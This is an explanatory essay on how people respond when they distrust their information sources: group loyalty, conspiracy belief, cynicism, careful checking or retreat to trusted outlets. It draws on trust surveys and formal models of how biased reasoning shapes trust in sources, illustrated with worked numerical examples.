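# How people respond when they can no longer trust their information sources: group loyalty, conspiracy belief, cynicism or checking

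## The claim, and how the possible responses are told apart

People learn most of what they know from sources they cannot check: teachers, doctors, newspapers, official statistics and, increasingly, AI chatbots. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence. It works well enough while the sources are mostly accurate and people can tell the good ones from the bad. Researchers in psychology, political science and communication have studied what people do when this is no longer true, or when they come to believe it isn't. One popular answer is that they believe whatever their own side believes. Other answers are that they take up conspiracy theories, doubt everything, check more carefully, or fall back on a few outlets they still trust. These answers predict different behavior, but people often fail to distinguish them in public debate.

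### Depending on other people's word

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction.

A car owner notices the engine cutting out but cannot tell a bad carburettor from a bad fuel pump, so the owner believes the mechanic. In principle the owner could learn enough to judge, but would then also have to learn cardiology to judge claims about the heartbeat and epidemiology to judge claims about cigarettes, and nobody has time to learn it all. Hardwig concluded that deferring to someone who knows more is usually rational, and that a person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder beliefs. Critics answer that the owner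 does have evidence of a kind, since a good reason to think the mechanic competent is also a reason to believe what the mechanic says about the carburettor. On either view, the belief is only as good as the grounds for trusting the mechanic, because the owner has no other support for it.

If a car still stalls after a repair, the owner can tell within days that the mechanic did a bad job. The harm from smoking is harder to recognize because it comes decades late and only to some smokers, and almost everyone has heard of somebody who smoked until ninety. No individual could have worked out the link from personal experience. Most of what people read in the news is more like the smoking case.

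### Worse sources, indistinguishable sources, and warnings about sources

Depending on others can go wrong in three ways. In a hypothetical town with ten garages, the eight honest ones display a certificate from a trade body.

Suppose four of the honest garages start cheating and lose their certificates. The sources have become less accurate, but an owner who looks for the certificate does as well as before, apart from the longer queue.

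Now suppose that all ten garages behave as they always did, but the two dishonest ones obtain perfect forgeries of the certificate. Eight in ten are still honest, but the owner can no longer tell which ones. Reasonable trust in a garage with a certificate drops from near certainty to 80%, and the honest garages lose customers.

Or suppose a radio host tells the town that every mechanic is a crook, while nothing changes at the garages. If people believe the host, they trust mechanics less, even though the mechanics are as accurate and as easy to tell apart as before.

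An information environment is degraded when sources have become less accurate, or when reliable and unreliable sources have become harder to tell apart. Perceived degradation is the belief that sources have become unreliable, whether or not they have. The radio host causes only perceived degradation. The sensible reaction depends on which kind of degradation, if any, has occurred. It makes sense to rely on the certificate while it still works, to get a second opinion once forgeries circulate, and to ask about the radio host's own record before giving up on mechanics. Similarly, a study that only warns people about fakes changes what they think of their sources, and it may not predict well what they would do if good and bad sources really did become indistinguishable.

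### The tribal hypothesis

A compact version of the tribal answer appears in the comments beneath Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay on how AI could make it easier or harder for people to work out what is true. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. (Its essay uses "epistemic dependence" in a narrower sense, for people who lose the ability to think critically because they hand their thinking to AI systems.)

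One commenter there describes "tribal cognition", a mode in which most of what people say, and even what they believe, serves to build and maintain alliances. It is most apparent on matters outside a person's immediate surroundings. The commenter does not claim to know fully when people enter this mode, but suggests that they do so when they feel threatened and seek affiliations that seem to offer security, or when a difficult information environment makes true perception "more difficult and less rewarded".

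The second trigger is that finding out what is true takes the same effort but works less often. If an hour's reading used to settle a question and now leaves it open, people have less reason to spend the hour, while the benefits of agreeing with their friends have not changed. On this account, they become more likely to agree with their friends. This can happen without a flood of fakes fooling anybody, because people are responding to the fact that they cannot tell what is real.

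The idea predates the worry about AI. Sleat (2023), in *Truth and Loyalty*, discusses it as "tribal epistemology" and quotes the journalist David Roberts, who wrote in 2017 that "good for our side" and "true" were beginning to blur into one. Sleat also quotes the writers Ivan Krastev and Stephen Holmes, who make the harsher claim that willingness to repeat a falsehood, such as that Barack Obama's birth certificate was fake, is a test of loyalty. A true statement would make a poor test, since outsiders would say it too. Edge's *Coalitional Instincts*, an essay on human evolution, proposes that the underlying psychology includes evolved mental programs for forming, joining, defending and attacking coalitions.

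Even if that is right, an instinct that is always there cannot explain why people would be more tribal this year than last. Under the hypothesis, the same person should rely more on their group as their sources get worse. Showing that partisans like to believe flattering news does not confirm this, because they might have done so just as much when their sources were reliable. Forethought's essay also mentions an opposite effect, in which people who lose trust create new ways to assess truth. In that case, worse sources would lead to more checking.

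### Five responses

If a town's newspaper turned out to have invented several stories and then reported lead in the drinking water, what would its readers do?

One response is in-group reliance, which means believing or rejecting a claim according to whether one's own group or its leaders endorse it. For example, some people dismiss a report if the mayor they voted for calls it a smear, but believe it if the mayor says it exposes a scandal. The definition doesn't specify a motive, because a reader may follow the mayor out of loyalty or because the mayor has usually been right, and the two look much the same from the outside.

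Others decide that the water company and the council have known about the lead for years and brought the newspaper down to suppress the story. This is conspiracy belief, the belief that a hidden, malevolent group is behind events and that official accounts conceal it. People who hold it have replaced one account with another, often a more detailed one, rather than stopped believing any account.

Cynicism is a settled expectation that sources deceive, so evidence that a source is reliable no longer counts. A cynic believes neither the newspaper nor the company nor the campaigners, and when an independent laboratory finds the water clean, the cynic wonders who paid the laboratory. General scepticism is milder. A sceptic is less ready to believe any claim, true or false, but a source with a good record can still persuade them.

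Careful checking means making an effort to test a claim or source against independent evidence, and being ready to accept an unwelcome result. For example, a person might send a sample of tap water to a laboratory or look up the regulator's readings. Searching online until a page agrees with one's first opinion doesn't count as careful checking.

The last group of readers drops the newspaper and turns to a broadcaster whose past reports have held up. Relying on a few trusted outlets takes little effort and no skill beyond choosing them. It is also the response that observers most easily confuse with in-group reliance, because people often trust outlets that share their politics. DiResta (2026), in *Crisis of Trust 2026*, cites a 2025 survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in which 38% of people said they would check doubtful news by going to a news source they trust.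 The three sources that Americans named most were CNN, Fox News and the BBC. DiResta concludes that "checking a trusted source" means checking with one's own team. The survey does not fully support this conclusion, because it measured where people say they would look without testing whether they would accept an unwelcome answer. The BBC is also a foreign broadcaster that neither American party can call its own.

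The five responses can overlap. A person may distrust all politicians, trust one podcaster completely, and check football scores carefully. Some people also stop following the news. DiResta cites the same survey's finding that 40% sometimes or often avoid it, which could reflect cynicism or tiredness.

### Discernment and general scepticism

Researchers can tell these responses apart by showing people a mix of true and false headlines and counting how many of each they believe. Discernment is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. The table uses invented numbers and assumes each reader sees 100 true and 100 false headlines.

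| Reader | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment (points) | Share of all headlines believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70 | 30 | 40 | 50% |
| Cynic | 50 | 10 | 40 | 30% |
| Careful checker | 75 | 15 | 60 | 45% |
| Partisan, rate per 100 when headlines suit their side | 80 | 50 | 30 | 65% |
| Partisan, rate per 100 when they do not | 40 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Partisan, with equal numbers of both | 60 | 30 | 30 | 45% |

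The cynic believes true and false headlines less often, by 20 points each, so the gap between them stays at 40 points. General scepticism has therefore risen without any change in discernment. The careful checker rejects half of the false headlines they used to believe and accepts a few more true ones, which widens the gap to 60 points.

Measuring only the share of believed headlines that are false would hide the difference between the cynic and the checker. The cynic believes 60 headlines, 10 of them false, and the checker believes 90, 15 of them false, so the share is one in six for both. But the checker believes 75 true headlines, 25 more than the cynic.

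The partisan's discernment is 30 points whether or not the headlines suit their side, so partisans can still tell true from false to some extent. The 40-point gap between headlines that suit their side and headlines that don't sets them apart, and it is the same for true headlines (80 against 40) and false ones (50 against 10). They therefore believe a convenient falsehood more readily than an inconvenient truth (50 against 40).

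Average trust is not enough to tell these readers apart. The checker and the partisan both believe 45% of what they see, down from 50%. A poll that asked only how much of the news they believe would show the same small decline for both, even though the checker has become better at telling true from false and the partisan worse. It would show the largest decline for the cynic, to 30%, although the cynic's discernment is unchanged. To distinguish them, researchers need headlines they know to be true or false, sorted by the side each headline favours.

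Psychologists often put the same distinction in terms of signal detection theory, a mathematical framework that began in the study of the senses. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* sets out the four possible outcomes: believing a true item (a hit), believing a false one (a false alarm), rejecting a true one (a miss) and rejecting a false one (a correct rejection). False alarms can become more common because a person has trouble telling true items from false ones or leans towards calling everything true.

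The theory measures discrimination with d′, which converts the two rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other. On that scale the reader at first scores about 1.05 and the cynic about 1.28, so the cynic looks somewhat more discerning even though the simple gap is 40 points for both. Two studies of the same people could therefore produce different results about whether doubt had helped them, depending on the measure used. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which pools the results of many experiments, also reports discernment separately from what it calls skepticism bias. Even layout can shift this bias, as participants doubted headlines more when they were shown as social media posts, or with a picture, than as plain text.

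### Current levels of trust

*Digital News Report 2026* (Egan, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) presents the Reuters Institute's latest annual survey of almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, 37% of respondents trust the news, the lowest level since the institute began measuring trust in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. Egan adds that people largely continue to trust the news providers they know best, which fits a retreat to a few outlets at least as well as it fits general cynicism.

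The figures that seem to fit the tribal hypothesis best come from the Trust Barometer, an annual survey by the public relations firm Edelman. Edelman (2026) questioned 33,938 people online in 28 countries in October and November 2025, and reports that 70% have an "insular trust mindset", meaning they are hesitant or unwilling to trust someone who differs from them. According to Edelman's press release, the share was 90% in Japan, 81% in Germany and 70% in the United States. Only 39% of respondents said they get information at least weekly from sources with a different political leaning from their own, down 6 percentage points from a year earlier. This share fell significantly in 20 of the 28 countries.

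The 70% is an average over four kinds of people: those with different core values, those who believe "different facts and trusts different sources", those who want to address society's problems differently, and those with a different culture, background or lifestyle. Only the second kind concerns information. The 70% also combines the 30% who are unwilling to trust such people with the 40% who are merely hesitant. Hesitating to trust someone who believes different facts is hardly tribal in itself, and a careful checker might do the same. The 39% has a similar weakness, because it depends on where respondents think an outlet leans and could fall simply because people follow less news of any kind.

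Other results from the same survey fit poorly with the headline. In Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2026), 74% of the insular respondents trust scientists, against 76% of everyone, and only 61% trust their neighbours. People who had withdrawn into their own tribe would presumably not trust scientists most. Trust in the media to "do what is right" rose by 2 points, to 54%, while the Reuters Institute found trust in news falling. The two surveys cover different countries and ask about different things, and the mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on either number alone.

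Edelman also has a commercial reason to prefer the 70% figure to the 30% figure, though this doesn't make the data false. Its remedy for insularity is "trust brokering", which it thinks employers are best placed to do, and in June it followed up with a special report on brand growth "in an insular world".

High trust does not prove that people are getting good information. China and the United Arab Emirates share the top of Edelman's trust index, but DiResta points out that respondents there may hide their real opinions and that tight media control conceals leaders' failures.

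Neither survey can show what causes what. In its press release, Edelman names an "information crisis" as one of four forces behind insularity, along with economic anxiety, pessimism about the future and declining trust in institutions, but the data on all four come from the same questionnaires. Among insular respondents, 61% have at least a moderate sense of grievance, compared with 45% of open respondents. That gap could appear if grievance makes people insular, if insularity makes them aggrieved, or if something else, such as losing a job, does both. The surveys also didn't measure how accurate respondents' sources were, so the fall to 37% could be a sound reaction to worse journalism, the result of politicians attacking journalists, or something else. To find out, researchers have to change only the reliability of people's sources, or only what people hear about that reliability, and then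 see whom they believe.

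## How people learn which sources to trust, and how small biases grow

Republicans and Democrats in the United States trust almost none of the same news sources. A Pew Research Center survey asked about 30 sources, and supporters of both parties were more likely to trust than distrust only two, Forbes and The Wall Street Journal (Bauder, *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources*). In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, the economists Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025) use a model to show that much the same split can develop even among people who only want to know the truth, and who weigh evidence correctly apart from one small mistake about themselves. The model leads to a short formula for trust, which also gives some idea of what to expect when sources get worse.

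### Judging a source without learning the answer

Unlike the owner of a repaired car, someone who reads about global warming or election fraud usually doesn't find out for certain who was right. In the model, a person considers a long series of such questions and never learns the answer to any of them. On each question, they have a source's report and their own view, which Gentzkow and colleagues call reasoning and which may come from logic or experience. On election fraud, for example, their view might combine what they saw at their polling place with a guess about how hard it would be to cheat unnoticed.

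The person concludes that a source is accurate if its reports tend to agree with this reasoning. This works well even when the reasoning is poor, provided that its errors are random. Someone whose guesses are only slightly better than chance will still agree with a good source a little more often than with a bad one, and over enough questions the difference becomes clear. They can then rely on the good source and become much better informed than they could have been alone.

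Problems start when a person's reasoning is biased and they believe it isn't. The bias may be innocent. For example, someone who went to good public schools may find it easier to think of the benefits of teachers' unions than the drawbacks. Psychologists have found that people tend to overlook or underestimate such biases in themselves.

### The formula

The model needs two numbers for each source and the same two for the person.

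| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | The true answer to a question, such as how much fraud there was |
| r | The answer that would suit conservatives best (−r suits liberals best) |
| α | The source's accuracy: the correlation of its reports with ω |
| β | The source's bias: the correlation of its reports with r |
| a | The accuracy of the person's own reasoning |
| b | The bias of the person's own reasoning |

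A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect mirror image. Positive bias leans conservative and negative bias leans liberal. The truth favours neither side on average, so ω and r are unrelated. With everything scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the source's report and the person's reasoning are:

report = αω + βr + noise

reasoning = aω + br + noise

On this scale, the correlation between the two is the average of their product. Multiplying them out gives aαω², bβr², some terms that contain both ω and r, and some that contain noise. The averages of ω² and r² are 1. The other terms average out to zero, because the truth, the party line and the noise are all unrelated to one another. That leaves:

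correlation between report and reasoning = aα + bβ

The person can observe this correlation, but misreads it. Believing that b is zero, they think the whole of it is a × (the source's accuracy). They know a, so they divide by it:

**trust = (aα + bβ) ÷ a = α + (b × β ÷ a)**

Trust in a source here means how accurate a person thinks the source is. It equals the source's true accuracy plus the person's error in judging it. This error is zero for a neutral source, positive for a like-minded source (one whose errors lean the same way as the person's own), and negative for a source whose errors lean the other way.

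Dividing by a makes small biases grow. If people's own reasoning is poor, even a perfect source will agree with it only slightly more often than chance. People know this, so they treat slight agreement as strong evidence that a source is good, even though a shared bias also produces slight agreement.

Suppose the person's bias is 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in their views. They can follow a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.8 and no bias, or a like-minded source with an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5. If their own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.4, they correctly trust the neutral source at 0.8. They trust the like-minded source at 0.5 + (0.08 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 0.6, which is 0.1 too high, but they still prefer the neutral source, which is more accurate.

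Suppose the accuracy of their reasoning falls to 0.1, perhaps because the questions have moved from local schools to foreign wars. Trust in the neutral source stays at 0.8, but trust in the like-minded source rises to 0.5 + (0.08 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 0.9. The person now trusts the like-minded source more, although they are no more biased than before and neither source has changed. With these sources, the switch happens once the person's accuracy drops below about 0.13.

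### What the formula implies when sources get worse

Gentzkow and colleagues did not study what happens when sources deteriorate, so applying their formula to that case is an inference from their model.

The person whose reasoning has an accuracy of 0.4 prefers the neutral source, but this changes if the accuracy of both sources falls to 30% of its original level while their bias stays the same. Trust in the neutral source falls to 0.24. The like-minded source's accuracy falls to 0.15, but the shared bias still adds 0.1, so trust in it is 0.25. The person now trusts the like-minded source slightly more, although it is less accurate.

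| Case | Trust in neutral source | Trust in like-minded source | Trust in source with the opposite bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Own accuracy 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Own accuracy 0.4, sources' accuracy × 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Own accuracy 0.4, sources' accuracy and bias × 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

This would produce what the tribal hypothesis predicts, even if people felt no fear or loyalty. They would turn to their own side's sources because the neutral source had lost some of the accuracy that mainly set it apart, while the effect of the shared bias had not shrunk.

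The last row shows that the result depends heavily on how sources degrade. If random errors creep into everything a source reports, such as more typing errors in a newspaper's figures, they dilute its slant along with its accuracy. Trust in every source then falls by the same proportion, and the neutral source stays ahead. The like-minded source gains only if sources lose accuracy but keep their slant, as a newspaper would if it sacked its reporters and filled the space with rumours its readers enjoy.

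The margins in these examples are also very small. When a person's own accuracy is 0.1, their reasoning has a correlation of 0.08 with the neutral source and 0.09 with the like-minded one. Telling those two numbers apart reliably would take tens of thousands of questions. The formula describes where beliefs settle in the very long run. In simulations by Gentzkow and colleagues, beliefs settled more slowly when people's own reasoning was noisier. Over a lifetime of reading the news, luck and first impressions could easily matter more than a gap of 0.01. If the bias were larger, people could notice the gap sooner.

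### Overconfidence and the feeling that one side is usually right

So far we have assumed that the person knows how accurate their own reasoning is. Suppose instead that they have to work this out too, and that they know which answer suits each party.

When a person's own accuracy (the correlation of their reasoning with the truth) is 0.1, their reasoning has a correlation of 0.08 with the neutral source and, because of their bias, 0.08 with the conservative position. They think they are unbiased, so they assume that both correlations arise only because the source and the conservative position follow the truth. Dividing each by 0.1 suggests that each has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so each would account for 64% of the variation in the truth. Because the source and the conservative position are unrelated to each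 other, these shares would add up to 128%, which is impossible.

One of the person's assumptions must be wrong. They never question that they are unbiased, so they conclude that their reasoning is more accurate than 0.1. The shares add up to 100% or less only if that accuracy is at least 0.113. With a true accuracy of 0.4, the shares are 64% and 4%, so there is no contradiction and the same bias doesn't force the person to be overconfident. When overconfidence does arise, it lowers trust in every source by the same proportion, so the ranking of the sources stays the same.

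The person also comes to believe that conservatives are usually right. They think their own conclusions are neutral, so when these line up with conservative positions, they infer a correlation of b ÷ a between those positions and the truth. If their own accuracy is 0.4, they infer a correlation of 0.2, although the real one is zero. This belief then distorts how they see the sources' slant, so that the neutral source seems to have a liberal bias of 0.16 and the like-minded source a conservative bias of 0.39 instead of its real 0.5. Gentzkow and colleagues add that people who overlook their opponents' biases as well as their own will blame disagreement on bad motives.

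### Reading a wider range of sources

A common suggestion is that people should read sources from both sides. In the model this sometimes helps and sometimes makes things worse.

If sources' reports contained only truth and slant, with no random noise, a reader could separate the two using just two sources with different slants, just as two equations are enough to find two unknowns. An unbiased reader would recover the truth exactly, but a biased reader would combine the reports to match their own reasoning as closely as possible, which would put some of the slant back in.

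A worked example of the effect on disagreement uses three invented outlets. One is neutral and perfectly accurate. The other two are partisan, each with an accuracy of 0.8, and have biases of 0.6 and −0.6. The readers are a conservative with a bias of 0.08 and a liberal with a bias of −0.08. Disagreement is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

If both readers' own accuracy is 0.4 and each can follow only one outlet, both choose the neutral one and their disagreement is 0. If they read all three outlets, it rises to 0.04. If their own accuracy is 0.16, each would choose the partisan outlet on their own side and their disagreement would be 0.35. Reading all three would reduce it to 0.20. So reading all three outlets reduces disagreement between people who would otherwise read only their own side's outlet, but slightly increases it between people who would have chosen the neutral one.

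A wider choice of outlets can also change what they publish. Gentzkow and colleagues find that a single outlet serving equal numbers of conservatives and liberals earns most by being accurate and unbiased. When new outlets are cheap to start, some adopt exactly the slant that one side or the other trusts most.

### Having no yardstick at all

People in the model never doubt their yardstick. Without something they take to be unbiased, they could not learn about any source.

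Gentzkow and colleagues suggest that the yardstick might be what the person's mother, the Bible or scientists say, rather than the person's own reasoning. Without a yardstick, the person can still notice that two newspapers usually agree. But the papers might agree because both are right, because both repeat the same irrelevant rumours, or because both reliably report the opposite of the truth. Reading more of them only confirms that they agree. If the person began by thinking that sources were as likely to mislead as to inform, they will always think so, and no report will change what they believe about the world.

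This resembles cynicism, except that a cynic expects to be deceived, whereas this person has no idea what to expect. Unlike a cynic, they would need only one trusted reference point to start learning again.

For the same reason, a scandal involving the source that people use to judge all the others could do unusual damage. Most of the "insular" people in Edelman's survey still trusted scientists, so many of them may well still share a standard for judging sources with the other side.

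### Other ways in which disagreement lasts

People can disagree indefinitely even if none of them is biased. Economists used to expect that two people who saw the same endless stream of evidence, and updated their beliefs by the rules of probability, would end up agreeing. This assumes they know what the evidence means, and *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even a tiny doubt about that can be enough to prevent agreement.

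In one of their examples, weapons inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites in a country have strong evidence of a secret weapons programme. If they find it everywhere they look, they start to suspect their instruments. Two inspectors may differ on how soon to blame the instruments, and taking more samples with the same instruments won't settle their disagreement.

Such disagreement can survive even as the doubt becomes very small if people's beliefs have "heavy tails", meaning that they give even extreme surprises an appreciable probability. It disappears if that probability falls as fast as it does in a normal bell curve. Even where it survives, the two people may hold almost identical views for a long time before they drift apart.

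When the information environment degrades, people have more reason to doubt what a given report means, so on this account they should disagree more. But the model has no mechanism that sorts them into camps, so they would split along party lines only if members of the same party shared the same doubts.

In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng attribute disagreement to a mistake they call pre-screening. A pre-screener uses an expert's statements to judge how credible the expert is, then counts the same statements again, at the new level of credibility, to judge the matter itself.

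Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug has a 50% chance of working. An expert has a 50% chance of being competent. A competent expert is right 80% of the time, and an incompetent one guesses. The expert reports on two separate trials and says both times that the drug works. Those reports should raise the chance that the drug works to 75%. A pre-screener first notes that the two reports agree, and so raises the chance that the expert is competent from 50% to 58%. They then use the 58% to judge the same two reports again, and conclude that the drug has a 79% chance of working.

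The error is small here, but it gives first impressions a lasting influence. Two people who hear the same experts in a different order can end up disagreeing about both the facts and the experts, even if they started with the same beliefs. Someone who started reading a source before it got worse might therefore keep trusting it longer than a newcomer would. That would divide people by when they started reading, not necessarily by party.

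*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models people who do not fully trust a source and have their own idea of how its signals relate to the truth. Their beliefs may drift towards one particular answer, move further in the direction they already leaned, or become more moderate. Which of these happens depends on how the source's real signals differ from what people imagine them to be. The level of trust affects only the size of the distortion. If this is right, a fall in trust alone cannot make people entrench views they would otherwise have moderated.

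### Distrusting people because they disagree

In the models so far, people judge sources by their reports. A simpler habit is to distrust anyone who holds a different opinion. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) examines how this habit affects researchers who share honest data.

Their motivating example is Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Some doctors believe it can persist after a short course of antibiotics and treat patients for much longer, but most disagree. Both camps seem to want to help patients and can read the same studies. But each discounts the other's evidence, because one side suspects quackery and the other suspects industry influence.

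In the computer model, a group of agents compares two options, A and B. The agents know that A succeeds half the time, but they don't know that B is better. Those who think B is better keep trying it, and everyone sees the results. Each agent gives less weight to results from agents whose beliefs are further from their own, and beyond a certain distance ignores them completely.

For example, one agent thinks there is a 60% chance that B is better, and a second agent thinks there is a 30% chance. The first agent tries B ten times and succeeds seven times, which raises its estimate to 88%. The second agent's estimate would rise to 68% if it fully trusted this result, but it discounts the result and reaches only 45%. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 to 43 points, so the second agent will give the first agent's next result even less weight.

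When agents trusted all results equally, every run of the simulation ended in agreement, usually on the right answer. With distrust, half the runs ended in permanent camps, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong answer. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the simulation's settings. The direction of the effects varied less with the settings. Greater distrust left more agents with false beliefs, and camps formed less often when B was much better than A, because the results were then clearer. By the same logic, evidence that becomes harder to interpret should produce more camps, which again supports the tribal hypothesis.

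However, permanent camps formed only when some agents lost all influence over others. If agents kept giving some weight to even their most distant colleagues, they always agreed eventually, but took two or three times as long as they did with full trust.

The follow-up paper *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the rule to agents who hold beliefs on several topics. Disagreement on one topic then reduces trust on the others, and beliefs about unrelated matters can become correlated. In this model, distrust creates the groups. A survey finding that people trust those who share their other opinions therefore does not show that they belonged to a group first and took their beliefs from it.

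Everyone in O'Connor and Weatherall's model is honest, so distrust only does harm. They point to another model in which one participant keeps producing misleading results, as the tobacco industry once did. In that model, the group does better if its members can learn to ignore evidence that fits badly with what they know. Whether it is reasonable for an individual to distrust people who disagree is a separate question.

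### Suspecting one's own bias

The most obvious assumption to relax in Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model is that people think themselves free of bias. The authors show that their main results survive when people suspect themselves of a very small one. A larger suspicion can make a real difference. If people believe that their own bias is b* and that a source's bias is β*, the formula becomes:

trust = α + (bβ − b*β*) ÷ a

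The person in the earlier example, whose own accuracy is 0.1, trusted the like-minded source at 0.9. If they suspect that they have a bias of 0.04, half of their real bias, and judge the slant of both sources correctly, their trust in the like-minded source falls to 0.5 + (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ 0.1 = 0.7. They again trust the neutral source more, at 0.8.

People need a fair idea of how slanted each source is, though not perfect self-knowledge. Someone who has spent years thinking themselves unbiased is likely to misjudge this slant too, seeing neutral sources as hostile and underestimating the slant of sources that favor their side.

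### Finding out who was right

Feedback removes the problem more directly. Someone who learns the true answers can check a source's reports against those answers rather than against their own reasoning. They would rate the neutral source at 0.8 and the like-minded source at 0.5, however biased or badly informed they were.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, call this outcome-based updating. They contrast it with expectation-based updating, in which people judge a source by whether its claims fit what they already believe. *We Might Be Wrong* (2019) describes outcome-based updating as highly effective if people keep track of both claims and outcomes. But Hahn and colleagues also found conditions in their simulations under which no strategy for judging the quality of evidence helps.

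Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested how feedback affects real people. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and said which contained more, and they were right about 70% of the time. They then heard a recorded adviser and could change their answer.

In one experiment with 46 people, two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Within each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant's first answer 80% of the time and the other 60%. The adviser who was often wrong but usually agreed resembled a like-minded source, because it agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong than when they were right. Half the participants heard a beep whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

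Without feedback, people said they trusted the advisers who agreed with them, and the advisers' accuracy made no detectable difference. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but agreement still had a smaller effect, even though participants could have learned that it was useless in itself.

Feedback made less difference to whose advice people followed. Even without it, accurate advisers had somewhat more influence than inaccurate ones, although agreement had a larger effect. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people give more weight to agreement when they feel sure of their own answer. This would help them spot good advisers, because people are more often right when they feel sure. The method might not work in politics if people feel surest about the questions where they are most biased.

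In another of the experiments, where the advisers' errors were unrelated to the participants' own, people preferred the better advisers, and feedback had no reliable effect on that preference. This fits the idea that agreement is a good guide to an adviser's accuracy unless the adviser shares the person's biases. Each condition had only 23 people, and the task was counting dots, which doesn't involve political identity.

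People get the least feedback on whether their sources are right about the subjects that divide them most. In Nautilus' *Why Misinformation Is About Who You Trust, Not What You Think*, an interview with O'Connor and Weatherall, Weatherall observes that people can deny climate change without anything going wrong in their lives as a result. The same is nearly true of germs, which most people have no microscope to see. Readers can check sources on football results, tomorrow's weather and who won an election, but the track record they could build from these would tell them little about whether an outlet slants its coverage of vaccines.

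## Whether trusting one's own side is reasonable

People who seldom find out whether their sources were right still have to believe somebody, and on divisive subjects many believe those who share their politics. Some researchers think this is because partisans put fitting in ahead of being right, while others think partisans want the truth and expect to hear it from their own side.

When their sources get worse, people who still care about the truth could sensibly rely more on their own side. If forged certificates mean a car owner can no longer tell good garages from bad ones, for example, the owner may reasonably choose the one a cousin recommends. Calling people "tribal" usually implies that they have stopped caring about the truth, but they may be relying on their own side for a similar reason.

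### Believing in order to belong

The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term identity-protective cognition for judging information in whatever way protects one's standing in a group. Suppose a shopkeeper in a conservative American town decides that climate change is a grave threat. She may lose friends and customers if she says so, while a mistaken view would do her almost no harm, because her opinion has no effect on the climate. She therefore has a practical reason to share her neighbours' view, but that reason is not evidence that the view is true.

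*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (Van Doorn, 2024) describes an experiment in which Kahan and colleagues asked people whether equally qualified scientists were experts on climate change, nuclear waste or gun control. Participants were more likely to call a scientist an expert if the scientist took the view that prevailed in the participant's own cultural group. This fits Kahan's explanation, but participants who cared only about accuracy could have given the same answers, because someone who sincerely believes that the group is right has a reason to doubt a scientist who disagrees.

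### The case for partisan trust

Several philosophers have defended partisan trust as a way of seeking the truth. Their combined argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot check most political claims, so they have to decide whom to believe.
2. A good source is competent (likely to know the answer) and benevolent (unlikely to mislead the listener).
3. Shared values are some evidence of both.
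4. A person who wants the truth will therefore give extra weight to sources on their own side.
5. If those sources are wrong, the person will end up with false beliefs without having reasoned badly.

On Kahan's account, people give this extra weight because they want to belong, whether or not shared values are evidence of anything.

Rini (2017), in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, argues that some partisanship about whom to believe is consistent with being a good reasoner. A person has reason to think that others who support the same party tend to get questions of value right, at least by that person's own standards. News involves many such questions, because editors, and friends who share stories, have to decide what deserves attention.

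Van Doorn adds that people in the same social position often know things that outsiders don't. A legislator from a working-class community, for example, may understand its problems better than a colleague from elsewhere. Values also affect how much evidence is enough. Someone in a rural area where environmental rules threaten the main employer may want stronger evidence before accepting claims about climate change, and may suspect that a scientist who has never thought about those jobs requires too little evidence.

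Levy (2023), in *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters*, compares people with false beliefs to a detective who reasons well but arrests the wrong person because the real criminal planted evidence. American conservatives think universities lean left, which Levy considers increasingly true. They therefore doubt that academics wish them well, and turn to apparent experts who share their values. But people who profit from false beliefs have "polluted" the information environment by imitating the usual signs of reliability, such as credentials and consensus.

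Kahan has found that Republicans who know more about science are more likely to reject climate science. This might be because they are better at defending their group's position. Levy thinks it is because they have a better idea of whom to defer to.

### From shared values to facts

Worsnip, in *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, objects that knowing which claims would matter if they were true is different from knowing which ones are true. A friend may be right that vaccine injuries deserve attention but be very bad at judging whether a vaccine caused a particular injury. Van Doorn's point about standards of evidence answers this objection only for borderline cases, because it cannot justify rejecting a finding that would also meet the stricter standard.

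Worsnip also denies that it is reasonable for people to trust a source merely because it seems reliable to them. For example, a racist's sincere belief that Black people are untrustworthy doesn't make it reasonable to disbelieve them.

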